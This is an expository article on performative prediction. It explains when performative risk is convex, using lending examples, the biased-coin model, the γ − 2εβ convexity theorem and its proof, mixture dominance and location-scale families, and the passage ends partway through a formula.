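# When is performative risk convex? The conditions for a unique optimum and for convergence

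## Performative risk and what it means for it to be convex

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose deployment changes the data they predict. In the usual example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) introduced the subject with a simple version of this example in *Performative Prediction*, and most of the definitions below are theirs. The feedback can also make a prediction less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge. Staff step in with preventive care, and the return visit may never happen.

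Economists worried about forecasts changing outcomes long before machine learning existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, answered that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. When both are single numbers between 0 and 1, the graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome.

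A bank wants to know which of its possible models has the smallest error after borrowers have reacted to it, and whether it could find that model by searching. That model is not necessarily one whose forecasts come true. The error after borrowers react, as a function of the model chosen, is called the performative risk. How hard the search is depends largely on the shape of this function, and above all on whether it is convex.

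### Models, data and risk

A model is a vector of parameters θ in a set Θ. The theory assumes that Θ is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes the straight line between any two of its points. A data point z usually consists of features and an outcome, such as an applicant's financial history and whether the applicant repaid. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for using model θ on z, such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual outcomes.

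Ordinary supervised learning assumes that every z comes from one fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces that distribution with a distribution map D, which assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that result from deploying θ. In lending, the map combines at least two effects, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. First, the model influences interest rates, which influence who defaults. A bank could perhaps deal with this by predicting default at a given rate. Second, applicants change their finances in response to the model, for example their payment patterns, which undermines the correlations the bank learned from its old records. D describes only the combined result of these effects, whatever their mechanisms.

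The map never changes. Deploying the same model in March and again in September yields the same distribution, whatever the bank deployed in between, and only deployment moves the data. Both are simplifying assumptions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also allows the data to drift independently of deployment, by mixing D(θ) with an outside distribution that varies over time.

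The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z has distribution D(θ).

Here θ enters twice, once through the loss and once through the data, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this. The decoupled risk pulls the two roles apart:

DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(Z; φ)], where Z has distribution D(θ).

This is the expected loss of model φ on the data that result from deploying θ, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). If one pictures DPR as a landscape over all pairs (θ, φ), performative risk is the height along the diagonal path where θ and φ coincide. (Papers disagree about the order of the arguments; Lee and Zrnic write the evaluated model first.)

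A performative optimum is a parameter vector that minimises performative risk. A stable point is one that minimises expected loss on the distribution it induces. If a bank deploys a stable point, gathers fresh data and refits its model, it gets the same model back. By definition, no stable point can have lower performative risk than an optimum, but neither property implies the other.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. To test for stability, the bank collects data under its current model, fits the best model to those data and compares the two. To test for optimality, it would have to know how well every other model would perform on the data that model would produce, and its records do not contain this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data collected under the deployed model give no reason to change it, though a different model might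 do far better on the data it would produce.

### Measuring the shift and the loss

Guarantees usually need a limit on how strongly the data react to the model. The standard measure of this reaction is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of soil with total weight one, the distance between two distributions is the smallest total of weight times distance carried that turns one pile into the other. For example, if tails is 0 and heads is 1, turning a fair coin into one that lands heads 60% of the time means moving a tenth of the mass one unit, so the distance is 0.1.

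The sensitivity ε of a distribution map D is the most that D(θ) can move, in Wasserstein-1 distance, per unit change in θ. If deploying θ places every data point at 0.5θ, then ε = 0.5. If ε = 0, the data do not depend on the model and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, show where sensitivity comes from in a small lending model. The bank lends to everyone whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least θ. Receiving a loan shifts the probability of an applicant's outcome by a fixed amount, say 0.2. Moving the threshold affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. If the density of scores never exceeds 1.5, a change of 0.1 in the threshold reverses the decision for at most 15% of applicants and moves at most 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the probability mass. The sensitivity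 is then at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Mahrous and Di Pietro measure the shift in total variation, which measures how much mass moves but not how far. Because an outcome that flips between 0 and 1 moves one unit, the same bound holds for the Wasserstein-1 distance here. Feedback is therefore strong when a loan makes a large difference to borrowers' outcomes, or when many applicants have scores near the threshold.

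A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, f(wa + (1 − w)b) ≤ w f(a) + (1 − w) f(b) for all points a and b and every weight w between 0 and 1. For example, f(θ) = θ² has the value 1 at θ = 1, while the line joining the points (0, 0) and (2, 4) on its graph has height 2 there. A function is concave if its negative is convex.

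Strong convexity also requires a minimum amount of curvature. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) call the performative risk λ-convex if subtracting (λ/2)‖θ‖² from it leaves a convex function. The same definition works for any function, and a function is strongly convex if it is λ-convex for some positive λ. For a smooth function in one dimension, λ is a lower bound on the second derivative, so θ² is 2-convex. The function |θ| is convex but not strongly convex. The function −θ² is λ-convex for λ = −2, and this negative value measures how far it falls short of convexity.

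The strong convexity constant γ is this same lower bound for the expected loss as a function of the model's parameters at a fixed data distribution. The squared loss (y − θ)² has γ = 2 whatever the distribution of y. Because the condition applies to the expected loss, the loss at each data point need not be convex. In an example from Lee and Zrnic, the loss is ½(θ − y)² − xθ², where x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This loss curves downwards at x = 1, but the xθ² terms cancel on average, so the expected loss is strongly convex with γ = 1.

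Smoothness β means that when the data point z moves by one unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, not z, changes by at most β. For example, the gradient of (y − θ)² with respect to θ is 2(θ − y), which changes by 1 when y goes from 3 to 3.5, so β = 2.

### What convexity guarantees

On a convex function, every local minimum is a global minimum. Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) attributes the success of algorithms on convex functions to this kind of step from local to global information. Suppose a is a local minimum of f and some other point b has a lower value. The straight line from (a, f(a)) to (b, f(b)) slopes downward, and the graph of f lies on or below it. There are therefore points arbitrarily close to a with values below f(a), which contradicts the assumption that a is a local minimum. So if the performative risk is convex, a bank that compares its model only with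 slight variations of it, and stops when none of them lowers the risk, has found a global minimum. If the risk is not convex, the bank may stop at a local minimum with no sign that a much better model exists elsewhere.

A convex function can have one minimiser, many, or none. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives examples of the last two cases. The function max(|x| − 1, 0) is zero everywhere from −1 to 1, so every point in that interval is a minimiser. The function exp(x) falls towards zero as x decreases but never reaches it, so it has no minimiser. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that every weighted average of minimisers is also a minimiser. If a convex risk has more than one best model, the best models therefore form a connected set, and none of them is isolated.

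Strong convexity rules out the flat stretch, because if two different points shared the lowest value, the function would have to dip below that value between them. It also rules out the endless descent of exp(x), because a strongly convex function eventually rises at least quadratically in every direction. A continuous strongly convex function therefore has exactly one minimiser on a nonempty closed convex set. The set must be closed because θ², for example, has no minimum on the positive numbers. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) shows that moving a distance r away from the minimiser raises the function by at least (λ/2)r². With λ = 1, if a bank's risk is within 0.02 of the lowest possible, its parameters are within 0.2 of the best ones.

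None of this affects whether a stable point exists. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome y is always 1 if θ < 1/2 and always 0 otherwise. The data distribution jumps at θ = 1/2, so it has no finite sensitivity. Refitting alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and there is no stable point. Yet the performative risk is (1 − θ)² when θ < 1/2 and θ² when θ ≥ 1/2. At every θ this is the larger of the two functions, both of which are strongly convex, so the performative risk is also strongly convex and has a unique optimum at 1/2.

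### The biased coin

Another example from Perdomo and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand, and its performative risk is convex in some cases and not in others. A feature X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given X, the outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, and otherwise 0. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, and the loss is the squared error (Y − θX − 1/2)².

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg et al., 2025) presents this example as a loan, where X describes the applicant and Y = 1 means repayment. Here μ is the difference X makes on its own, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. For instance, a larger θ might earn applicants with X = 1 better terms, which would help them repay. A unit change in θ moves a fraction ε of the probability mass by one unit, so ε is also exactly the sensitivity of this map.

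To find the performative risk, write q = μ + εθ, so that Y has mean 1/2 + qX. The expected squared error is the variance of Y plus the square of the gap between its mean and the prediction. An outcome that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p). Here that equals 1/4 − q²X², or 1/4 − q², because X² is always 1. The gap is (q − θ)X, and its square is (q − θ)². Adding the two gives

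PR(θ) = 1/4 − q² + (q − θ)² = 1/4 − 2qθ + θ²,

and putting μ + εθ back in place of q gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is a parabola that opens upwards when ε is below 1/2. Its slope, 2(1 − 2ε)θ − 2μ, is then zero at the performative optimum θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). To find the stable point, we hold q fixed at the value that the deployed model θ produced and minimise 1/4 − 2qφ + φ² over φ, which gives φ = q. A stable model is the minimiser for the q it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε).

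For μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the table compares the stable point and the optimum with the model θ = μ, which would be best if there were no feedback.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment at X = 1 | Actual repayment at X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
| Stable point | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
| Performative optimum | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

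The stable model predicts its borrowers' repayment rates exactly. The optimal model overstates how often borrowers with X = 1 repay, but it has lower risk because exaggerating the difference between the two groups pushes their repayment rates further from 1/2, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. The variance falls from 0.2322 to 0.2275, a larger change than the squared error of 0.0025 that the exaggeration adds. The gap between the two models is small here because the risk is convex. Its curvature is 2(1 − 2ε) = 1, which is half the curvature of the loss but still positive, so the optimum is unique.

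If ε rises to 1/2, with μ = 0 and θ ranging from −1 to 1, the performative risk is 1/4 for every θ. It is therefore convex, and every model is optimal.

At ε = 0.75, still with μ = 0, the probabilities stay between 0 and 1 as long as θ lies between −2/3 and 2/3. The performative risk is 1/4 − θ²/2, which is concave. The only stable point is θ = 0, where the risk reaches its maximum of 0.25. The risk is lowest at the two endpoints, where it is 1/36, or about 0.028. At θ = 2/3, every applicant with X = 1 repays and every applicant with X = −1 defaults, and the model's predictions of 7/6 and −1/6 are each off by 1/6. At θ = −2/3, the two groups' outcomes and predictions are swapped, and the risk is the same. If a bank starts at either endpoint and keeps retraining, each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so the risk rises toward its maximum at θ = 0.

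Perdomo and colleagues used a variant of this coin to prove that performative risk can be concave even when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the sensitivity is low enough for retraining to converge. The change at ε = 1/2 is a case of a general threshold, γ/(2β), with γ = β = 2.

Through all of this the loss stayed the same. It is squared error, with curvature 2 in the model's parameters at any fixed distribution. The decoupled risk of the coin is

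DPR(θ, φ) = 1/4 − 2μφ − 2εθφ + φ².

This is convex in φ and linear in θ, so it is convex in each. The term −2εθφ becomes −2εθ², which is concave, only when φ = θ. Miller and colleagues make the general point that convexity in each argument separately does not make the performative risk convex. Guaranteeing convexity therefore requires further assumptions about the loss and about how the data respond to the model.

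## The curvature of the risk and the threshold on the strength of the shift

A smooth function of one variable is convex exactly when its second derivative is never negative. Since PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), the second derivative of the performative risk is the sum of three terms, one from the loss, one from the response of the data, and one from their interaction. Bounding each term separately gives a limit on how strongly the data can react before convexity is no longer guaranteed.

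### Where the curvature comes from

Take θ to be a single number for now. In DPR(θ, φ), θ determines the data and φ is the model under evaluation. Moving along the diagonal changes both at the same rate, so the slope of the performative risk is the sum of two slopes:

PR′(θ) = ∂DPR/∂θ + ∂DPR/∂φ, evaluated at φ = θ.

Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction*, use these slopes to tell stable points from optima. The slope in φ is zero at a stable point in the interior of Θ, while the two slopes sum to zero at an interior optimum. For the biased coin with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the slope in φ at the stable point 0.133 is zero, but the slope in θ is −0.067, so a slightly larger θ would lower the risk. At the optimum, θ = 0.2, the slope in φ is 0.1 and the slope in θ is −0.1.

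Differentiating once more gives the curvature:

PR″(θ) = ∂²DPR/∂φ² + ∂²DPR/∂θ² + 2 ∂²DPR/∂θ∂φ, again at φ = θ.

The loss term, ∂²DPR/∂φ², is the curvature of the expected loss as the model changes and the data stay fixed, and it is the only term in ordinary supervised learning. The data term, ∂²DPR/∂θ², is the curvature of a fixed model's expected loss as the parameters that generate the data change. The cross term, ∂²DPR/∂θ∂φ, is the rate at which the slope of the expected loss in φ changes as the data shift. With several parameters, the same formula holds along every straight line through Θ, and the performative risk is convex if the total is non-negative at every point and in every direction.

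For the coin, DPR(θ, φ) = 1/4 − 2μφ − 2εθφ + φ². The loss term is 2, the data term is 0 and the cross term is −2ε, so the curvature is 2 + 0 + 2(−2ε) = 2 − 4ε.

If the decoupled risk is convex in each argument separately, the loss term and the data term are non-negative, but the cross term can still take any value. Perdomo's 2023 thesis illustrates this with the product uv, which is linear, and therefore convex, in each variable when the other is fixed. Along the line u = v it equals u², which is convex, but along u = −v it equals −u², which is concave. Even strong convexity in each argument separately does not guarantee that the performative risk is convex. The function ½θ² + ½φ² − 3θφ has curvature 1 in each argument, but on the diagonal θ = φ it equals −2θ², which is concave.

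The performative risk is convex whenever the decoupled risk is jointly convex, meaning convex along every line in the (θ, φ) plane, because the diagonal is one of those lines. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that the decoupled risk is jointly convex when the loss is jointly convex in the data and the model and each data point moves linearly with θ. But the performative risk can be convex without joint convexity. The coin's decoupled risk is a saddle for every nonzero ε, because its data term is zero and its cross term is not, yet its performative risk is convex up to ε = 1/2.

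### Pictures of the surface

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also drew the decoupled risk as a surface, with the data parameters θ on one horizontal axis, the model parameters φ on the other, and the performative risk as a black line along the diagonal. In their simplest picture, the data come from a mixture of two bell curves whose centres move linearly with θ, and the loss is zφ. If the mean of the data is aθ + b, the decoupled risk is (aθ + b)φ. Its loss and data terms are zero and its cross term is a, so the surface is a saddle. When a is positive, the surface curves upwards along the diagonal. The performative risk aθ² + bθ is then convex, and all of its curvature comes from the interaction between model and data.

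Another plot uses *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset of borrowers that is a standard benchmark in this field. The model is a neural network with 100 hidden neurons, and simulated applicants adjust their features in response to it. The model has far too many parameters to plot, so Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues chose a centre point and a random direction, and moved both the data parameters and the model parameters along it. The diagonal of the plot therefore still shows performative risk. The resulting surface is much rougher, and the performative risk along the diagonal is not convex. A convex function must be convex along every line, so this one slice is enough to rule out convexity. Proving convexity would take more than one slice.

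### The theorem

Miller and colleagues found conditions that bound all of the terms at once. Suppose that:

- on each distribution that some model in Θ induces, the expected loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, with constant γ;
- the loss has smoothness β;
- the distribution map has sensitivity ε;
- mixture dominance holds, meaning that for every fixed model φ, DPR(θ, φ) is a convex function of θ.

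Then the performative risk is λ-convex for λ = γ − 2εβ. If ε is below γ/(2β), λ is positive and the performative optimum is unique. At ε = γ/(2β) the risk is still convex, but it may have many minimisers, as in the coin example at ε = 1/2 when μ = 0.

The constant follows from the formula for the curvature.

| Term | Assumption | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss term | Strong convexity γ | At least γ |
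| Data term | Mixture dominance | At least 0 |
| Cross term | Smoothness β and sensitivity ε | Between −εβ and εβ |

The bounds on the loss term and the data term restate the assumptions, but the bound on the cross term needs a short argument. The slope of the expected loss in φ is the average of the slopes at individual data points. Moving a data point a distance r changes the slope there by at most βr. Changing θ by one unit moves the data an average distance of at most ε, so the average slope changes by at most εβ. This bounds the cross term, which counts twice in the curvature, so the curvature is at least γ − 2εβ.

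Because ε enters only through the product εβ, the units of the data do not matter. If a bank records incomes in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the data move a thousandth as far, so ε falls by a factor of 1,000, but β rises by the same factor.

### Why the loss must curve, and how much

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, even a weak shift can make the performative risk non-convex. For example, if the data sit at z = εθ and the loss is −βφz, which is linear in φ, then γ = 0 and the performative risk is −εβθ², which is concave for every positive ε.

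The gradient must also respond to the data at a bounded rate. Let θ range from 0 to 1, place the data at εθ again, and let the loss be ½φ² − φ√z. This loss has γ = 1, and mixture dominance holds because −φ√(εθ) is convex in θ when φ is not negative. But the slope of √z is unbounded near zero, so no finite β exists. The performative risk is ½θ² − √ε·θ^(3/2), which has negative curvature wherever θ is below 9ε/16, so it is non-convex near zero however small ε > 0 is.

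The theorem requires strong convexity only of the expected loss, whereas Perdomo and colleagues had assumed it at every data point. The difference matters in linear regression, for example. With two or more features, the squared error (y − x·θ)² at a single data point is never strongly convex, because it does not change when θ moves at right angles to the feature vector x. The average of this error over people with different features is usually strongly convex, and γ is then twice the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ.

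This makes the threshold depend on how strongly the features are correlated. Suppose a bank uses two features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model affects only the outcome y. If the features are uncorrelated, γ = 2. If their correlation is 0.9, many different pairs of coefficients give almost the same predictions, and γ falls to 0.2. The smoothness β is 2√2 in both cases, so the threshold falls from about 0.35 to 0.035.

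The bank could raise the threshold by adding a penalty (α/2)‖θ‖² to its loss. The penalty does not involve the data, so it raises γ by α and leaves β, ε and mixture dominance unchanged. A large enough α makes the penalised risk convex. But the bank is then minimising a different function, whose minimiser is closer to zero.

Miller and colleagues tighten the bound on the cross term by separating static variables, whose distribution is the same under every model, from performative variables, whose distribution depends on the model. Smoothness and sensitivity have to hold only for the performative variables, and the product εβ can vary with the static ones. The bound then uses the average of εβ. Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to a group with β = 3 and ε = 0.1, the other half belong to a group with β = 1 and ε = 0.7, and nobody changes group. The average product is 0.5, so the bank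 needs a γ of 1 to be sure of convexity. Multiplying the largest β by the average sensitivity of 0.4 would give 1.2 and raise the required γ to 2.4.

### The proof

The argument from second derivatives requires the decoupled risk to be twice differentiable. The proof by Miller and colleagues avoids this. It relies on another description of λ-convexity: a differentiable function f is λ-convex exactly when

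f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

for all θ and θ′. In words, the function lies above each of its tangents by at least a quadratic amount.

∇₁ is the gradient of DPR in its first argument, which sets the data, and ∇₂ is the gradient in its second. Replacing θ by θ′ changes the performative risk from DPR(θ, θ) to DPR(θ′, θ′) in two steps. First the data change while the model stays at θ, and then the model changes while the data stay at D(θ′).

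For the change of data, mixture dominance makes DPR(·, θ) convex, so it lies above its tangent at θ:

DPR(θ′, θ) − DPR(θ, θ) ≥ ∇₁DPR(θ, θ)·(θ′ − θ).

For the change of model, strong convexity on the distribution D(θ′) gives

DPR(θ′, θ′) − DPR(θ′, θ) ≥ ∇₂DPR(θ′, θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The second inequality has the gradient on the new data on its right side. If it had the gradient on the old data, ∇₂DPR(θ, θ), adding the two inequalities would complete the proof with λ = γ, since ∇PR(θ) is the sum of ∇₁DPR(θ, θ) and ∇₂DPR(θ, θ). Smoothness and sensitivity bound the error from replacing one gradient with the other. As a function of z, ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) changes by at most β‖θ′ − θ‖ per unit of z, and the distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most ε‖θ′ − θ‖ apart. By the soil argument, whose general form is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, the error is at most εβ‖θ′ − θ‖².

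Adding everything up gives

PR(θ′) ≥ PR(θ) + ∇PR(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The last coefficient is λ/2, where λ = γ − 2εβ. Strong convexity contributes γ/2, and the shift in the data subtracts εβ.

The published version writes ∇₁DPR in terms of the probability density of D(θ), and so assumes that a density exists and varies smoothly with θ. The result does not depend on this. Let m = wθ + (1 − w)θ′ be a point between θ and θ′. Mixture dominance bounds DPR(m, m) by the weighted average of DPR(θ, m) and DPR(θ′, m). Strong convexity then compares model m with model θ on D(θ), and with model θ′ on D(θ′). The gradients left over differ only in their data distributions, so smoothness and sensitivity bound the difference as before. The outcome is

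PR(m) ≤ w PR(θ) + (1 − w) PR(θ′) − w(1 − w)(γ/2 − εβ)‖θ′ − θ‖²,

which is λ-convexity with the same λ, and nothing in the argument differentiates the data distribution. It therefore covers outcomes that take only the values 0 and 1, and data that sit at a single point.

### The threshold is tight

No argument from the same assumptions could give a better constant. Miller and colleagues show this with an example in which every data point equals εθ and the loss is

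ℓ(z; θ) = −βθ·z + (γ/2)‖θ‖².

The decoupled risk is −εβθ·φ + (γ/2)‖φ‖². Its loss term is exactly γ, its data term is exactly 0 and its cross term is exactly −εβ, so each term sits at the worst value that the assumptions allow. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ‖²,

which changes from convex to concave as ε passes γ/(2β).

Above that threshold, the stable point can be the worst model in Θ, as it was for the coin at ε = 0.75 and μ = 0, and its risk can exceed the optimum's by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, when γ = β = 1, ε = 0.6 and θ is between −10 and 10, the performative risk is −0.1θ². The only stable point is θ = 0, where the risk is at its maximum of 0. The risk is −10 at either end of the range, and widening the range to ±100 lowers it to −1,000. Retraining still converges to θ = 0. Under the theory's usual assumptions, retraining converges to the stable point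 whenever ε is below γ/β, which is twice the threshold for convexity.

Perdomo and colleagues had come across the same threshold a year earlier, without a general theorem about it. They used a variant of the coin to prove that performative risk can be concave. In this variant, θ ranges from 0 to 1, ε is at least 1/2, and μ is small enough that μ + ε lies between −1/2 and 1/2. With ε = 0.75 and μ = −0.25, for example, the risk is 1/4 + θ/2 − θ²/2, which equals 0.25 at both ends of the range and rises to 0.375 in the middle. With γ = β = 2, the coin's curvature of 2 − 4ε equals γ − 2εβ, so the coin is a second tight example, with random outcomes instead of a single point.

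Miller and colleagues summarise the theorem informally by writing that the performative risk is "guaranteed to be convex if and only if" ε ≤ γ/(2β). At or below this threshold, every problem that satisfies the assumptions has a convex performative risk. Above it, at least one problem that satisfies the other assumptions does not, so knowing γ, β and ε is no longer enough to establish convexity. Many problems above the threshold still have a convex risk. If the coin's ε were −0.75, so that outcomes moved away from predictions, its sensitivity would be 0.75, above the threshold of 1/2, but its risk would be convex, with curvature 5. When the data shift linearly with θ, a loss that curves in z can keep the risk convex at any sensitivity.

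In the earlier example where the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at θ = 1/2, the performative risk is strongly convex even though no finite ε exists. Mixture dominance also fails there, because the expected loss of a fixed model is a step function of θ.

Therefore, if a bank estimates εβ and finds it above γ/2, its risk may still be convex, but the threshold does not guarantee it. To prove convexity, the bank would have to examine the data term or the cross term more closely.

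### What mixture dominance requires

Of the four assumptions, mixture dominance was the new one, and it restricts how the data respond in a way that a small ε does not. In full, it requires that for all θ and θ′ in Θ, every weight w between 0 and 1 and every model φ in Θ,

DPR(wθ + (1 − w)θ′, φ) ≤ w DPR(θ, φ) + (1 − w) DPR(θ′, φ).

The right-hand side is the expected loss of φ on a mixture of two datasets. Suppose half of a bank's branches deploy θ, the other half deploy θ′, and customers react only to their own branch. The bank could instead deploy the average of the two models everywhere. Mixture dominance with w = 1/2 requires any model φ to have an expected loss at least as low on the data from the average model as on the pooled data from the two halves.

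Miller and colleagues verify the condition using stochastic orders, which compare random variables by their expected values under classes of functions. A random variable X is below Y in the convex order if E[g(X)] ≤ E[g(Y)] for every convex function g. X and Y must then have the same mean, because g(x) = x and g(x) = −x are both convex, and Y must have at least as much variance, because g(x) = x² is convex. For example, the constant 1/2 is below a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. Equivalently, one can produce Y by drawing X and adding noise that averages zero whatever the value of X.

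If the loss is convex in z, mixture dominance follows whenever the data from an averaged model are below the mixture of the original models' data in the convex order. Suppose deploying θ places every data point at 0.5θ. The average of the models θ = 0 and θ = 2 is θ = 1, which places all the data at 0.5, while an equal mixture of their data has half the points at 0 and half at 1. Both distributions have mean 0.5, but the mixture is more spread out, so the average of any convex loss is at least as high on the mixture. The same reasoning covers all location-scale families, in which θ shifts or stretches a fixed distribution linearly.

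Requiring the loss to be convex in the data is unusual, as Perdomo's thesis remarks, since optimisers normally choose the model and take the data as given. In performative prediction, the choice of model also affects the data. Squared error is convex in the outcome y, but a capped loss is not, so the extra spread of the mixture can lower the expected capped loss instead of raising it.

Statisticians studied this property of distributions long before performative prediction. Miller and colleagues cite a 2007 book on stochastic orders by Moshe Shaked and George Shanthikumar, who developed the idea of stochastic convexity. A family of random variables X(θ) is stochastically convex if E[g(X(θ))] is a convex function of θ for every convex g. Equivalently, the distribution of X at a weighted average of two parameters is below the corresponding mixture of their distributions in the convex order.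 Mixture dominance has to hold only for the losses of models in Θ, not for every convex function, but it has to hold for those losses even when they are not convex in z.

The condition is easiest to check for an outcome that is either 0 or 1. If the probability of a 1 is linear in θ, say a + b·θ, then averaging two models averages the two probabilities. The averaged model therefore produces the same data distribution as the mixture of the two models' distributions. Mixture dominance then holds with equality for every loss, convex or not, which is why the coin's data term is zero.

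A probability that is not linear can break the condition. Suppose a bank forecasts a single default rate θ, between 0 and 0.4, for a group of borrowers who would default 10% of the time if left alone. When the forecast exceeds 15%, the bank offers help, and every percentage point above 15% prevents 0.4 percentage points of default. The default rate is then

p(θ) = 0.1 for θ ≤ 0.15, and p(θ) = 0.1 − 0.4(θ − 0.15) for θ > 0.15.

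With squared error, γ = β = 2, so the threshold is 1/2. The sensitivity is 0.4, and under mixture dominance the theorem would give a strongly convex risk with λ = 0.4. But the performative risk, p(θ)(1 − 2θ) + θ², has two separate local minima:

| Forecast θ | Actual default rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0900 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0925 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.0880 |

A bank that starts with the accurate forecast of 10% and tries nearby values finds only higher risk. To find the lower risk at 20%, it would have to search past 15%, where help begins. A forecast of 20% is far too high, but it triggers enough help to make default rarer and so easier to predict.

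The table also shows how mixture dominance fails. The forecast 0.15, halfway between 0.10 and 0.20, leads to a default rate of 10%, whereas an equal mixture of the data from the other two forecasts has a default rate of 9%. For any forecast φ below 1/2, the expected loss φ² + p(1 − 2φ) rises with the default rate p, so every forecast in Θ has a higher expected loss on the data from the forecast 0.15 than on the mixture. Lowering the sensitivity does not fix this. If help prevented only 0.04 percentage points of default per point, the second minimum would disappear, but the slope of the risk would still drop suddenly at 15%, so the risk would not be convex.

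For forecasts below 1/2, mixture dominance here is equivalent to p being a convex function of θ. An intervention satisfies this if it starts at the lowest predicted risks and has diminishing returns, so that each additional point of predicted risk lowers the probability of default by less than the one before. An intervention that starts only above a cutoff violates it. If Θ contains forecasts on both sides of 1/2, the factor 1 − 2φ takes both signs, so p must be linear.

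Smooth maps can violate the condition too. Kehrenberg and colleagues plot the decoupled risk for data with mean √(a₁θ + a₀) and the loss z(φ² + 1). The square root is concave, so when a₁ is not zero the data term is negative wherever the mean is positive, and mixture dominance fails throughout. The performative risk is still convex where the other terms outweigh the data term. With a₀ = a₁ = 1, they do so at every θ ≥ 0, but at θ = −0.5 they sum to zero, and the total curvature is about −0.88.

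## Shifts that are linear in the parameters

The threshold γ/(2β) is derived by setting the data term to zero, its smallest possible value under mixture dominance. The data term is often larger. Suppose that each data point shifts linearly with θ and that the loss curves upwards in the data. Then the data term grows with the square of the shift's strength, while the cross term, which can destroy convexity, grows only linearly. So beyond a certain point, a stronger shift makes the risk more convex.

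### Location-scale families

In a location-scale family, one produces a data point under model θ by drawing z₀ from a fixed base distribution with mean zero and setting

z = (S₀ + S(θ))z₀ + c₀ + Mθ.

The vector c₀ + Mθ is the location, or centre, of the data. The matrix S₀ + S(θ), where S(θ) is linear in θ, is the scale, which stretches the data around that centre. If S(θ) is zero for every θ, changing θ moves the data without changing their spread, and the map is a location family.

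Kehrenberg and colleagues place these maps inside a much wider class, the base-distribution families, in which z can be any function of z₀ and θ. Data with mean √(a₁θ + a₀), for which mixture dominance failed, belong to this wider class but do not form a location-scale family, because the mean is not linear in θ.

Every location-scale family satisfies mixture dominance if the loss is convex in z. Miller and colleagues prove this with a coupling, which generates data from two distributions using the same random draw. Let θ and θ′ be two models, and let m = wθ + (1 − w)θ′ be their weighted average. The coupling draws z₀ and independently picks θ with probability w or θ′ with probability 1 − w. Let z be the data point that m produces from z₀, and let z′ be the one that the chosen model produces from z₀. Then z has the distribution D(m), and z′ has the mixture distribution wD(θ) + (1 − w)D(θ′).

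For any given z₀, the data point changes linearly with the parameters, so the average of z′ over the choice of model is z. The mixture's data are therefore the averaged model's data plus noise with mean zero. This means D(m) is below the mixture in the convex order, so the expected loss is at least as high on the mixture as on D(m).

For example, let z₀ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z = θ + (1 + θ)z₀. The data are at −1 and 1 when θ = 0, at −1 and 5 when θ = 2, and at −1 and 3 under the average model, θ = 1. If the loss is z², its mean is 5 under the average model and 7 under an equal mixture of the distributions for θ = 0 and θ = 2.

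The published proof assumes that the scale matrix is invertible in order to recover z₀ from z. The argument above doesn't need this assumption because it works with z₀ directly.

### A loss that curves in the data

The loss is strongly convex in the data, with constant γ_z, if for every fixed model its curvature in z is at least γ_z in every direction. For example, ½(z − θ)² has γ_z = 1. If the distribution map is a location-scale family with sensitivity ε, and the loss has constants γ, β and γ_z, then Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is λ-convex, where λ is the larger of

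γ − β²/γ_z

and

γ − 2εβ + γ_z(σ_M² + σ_S²).

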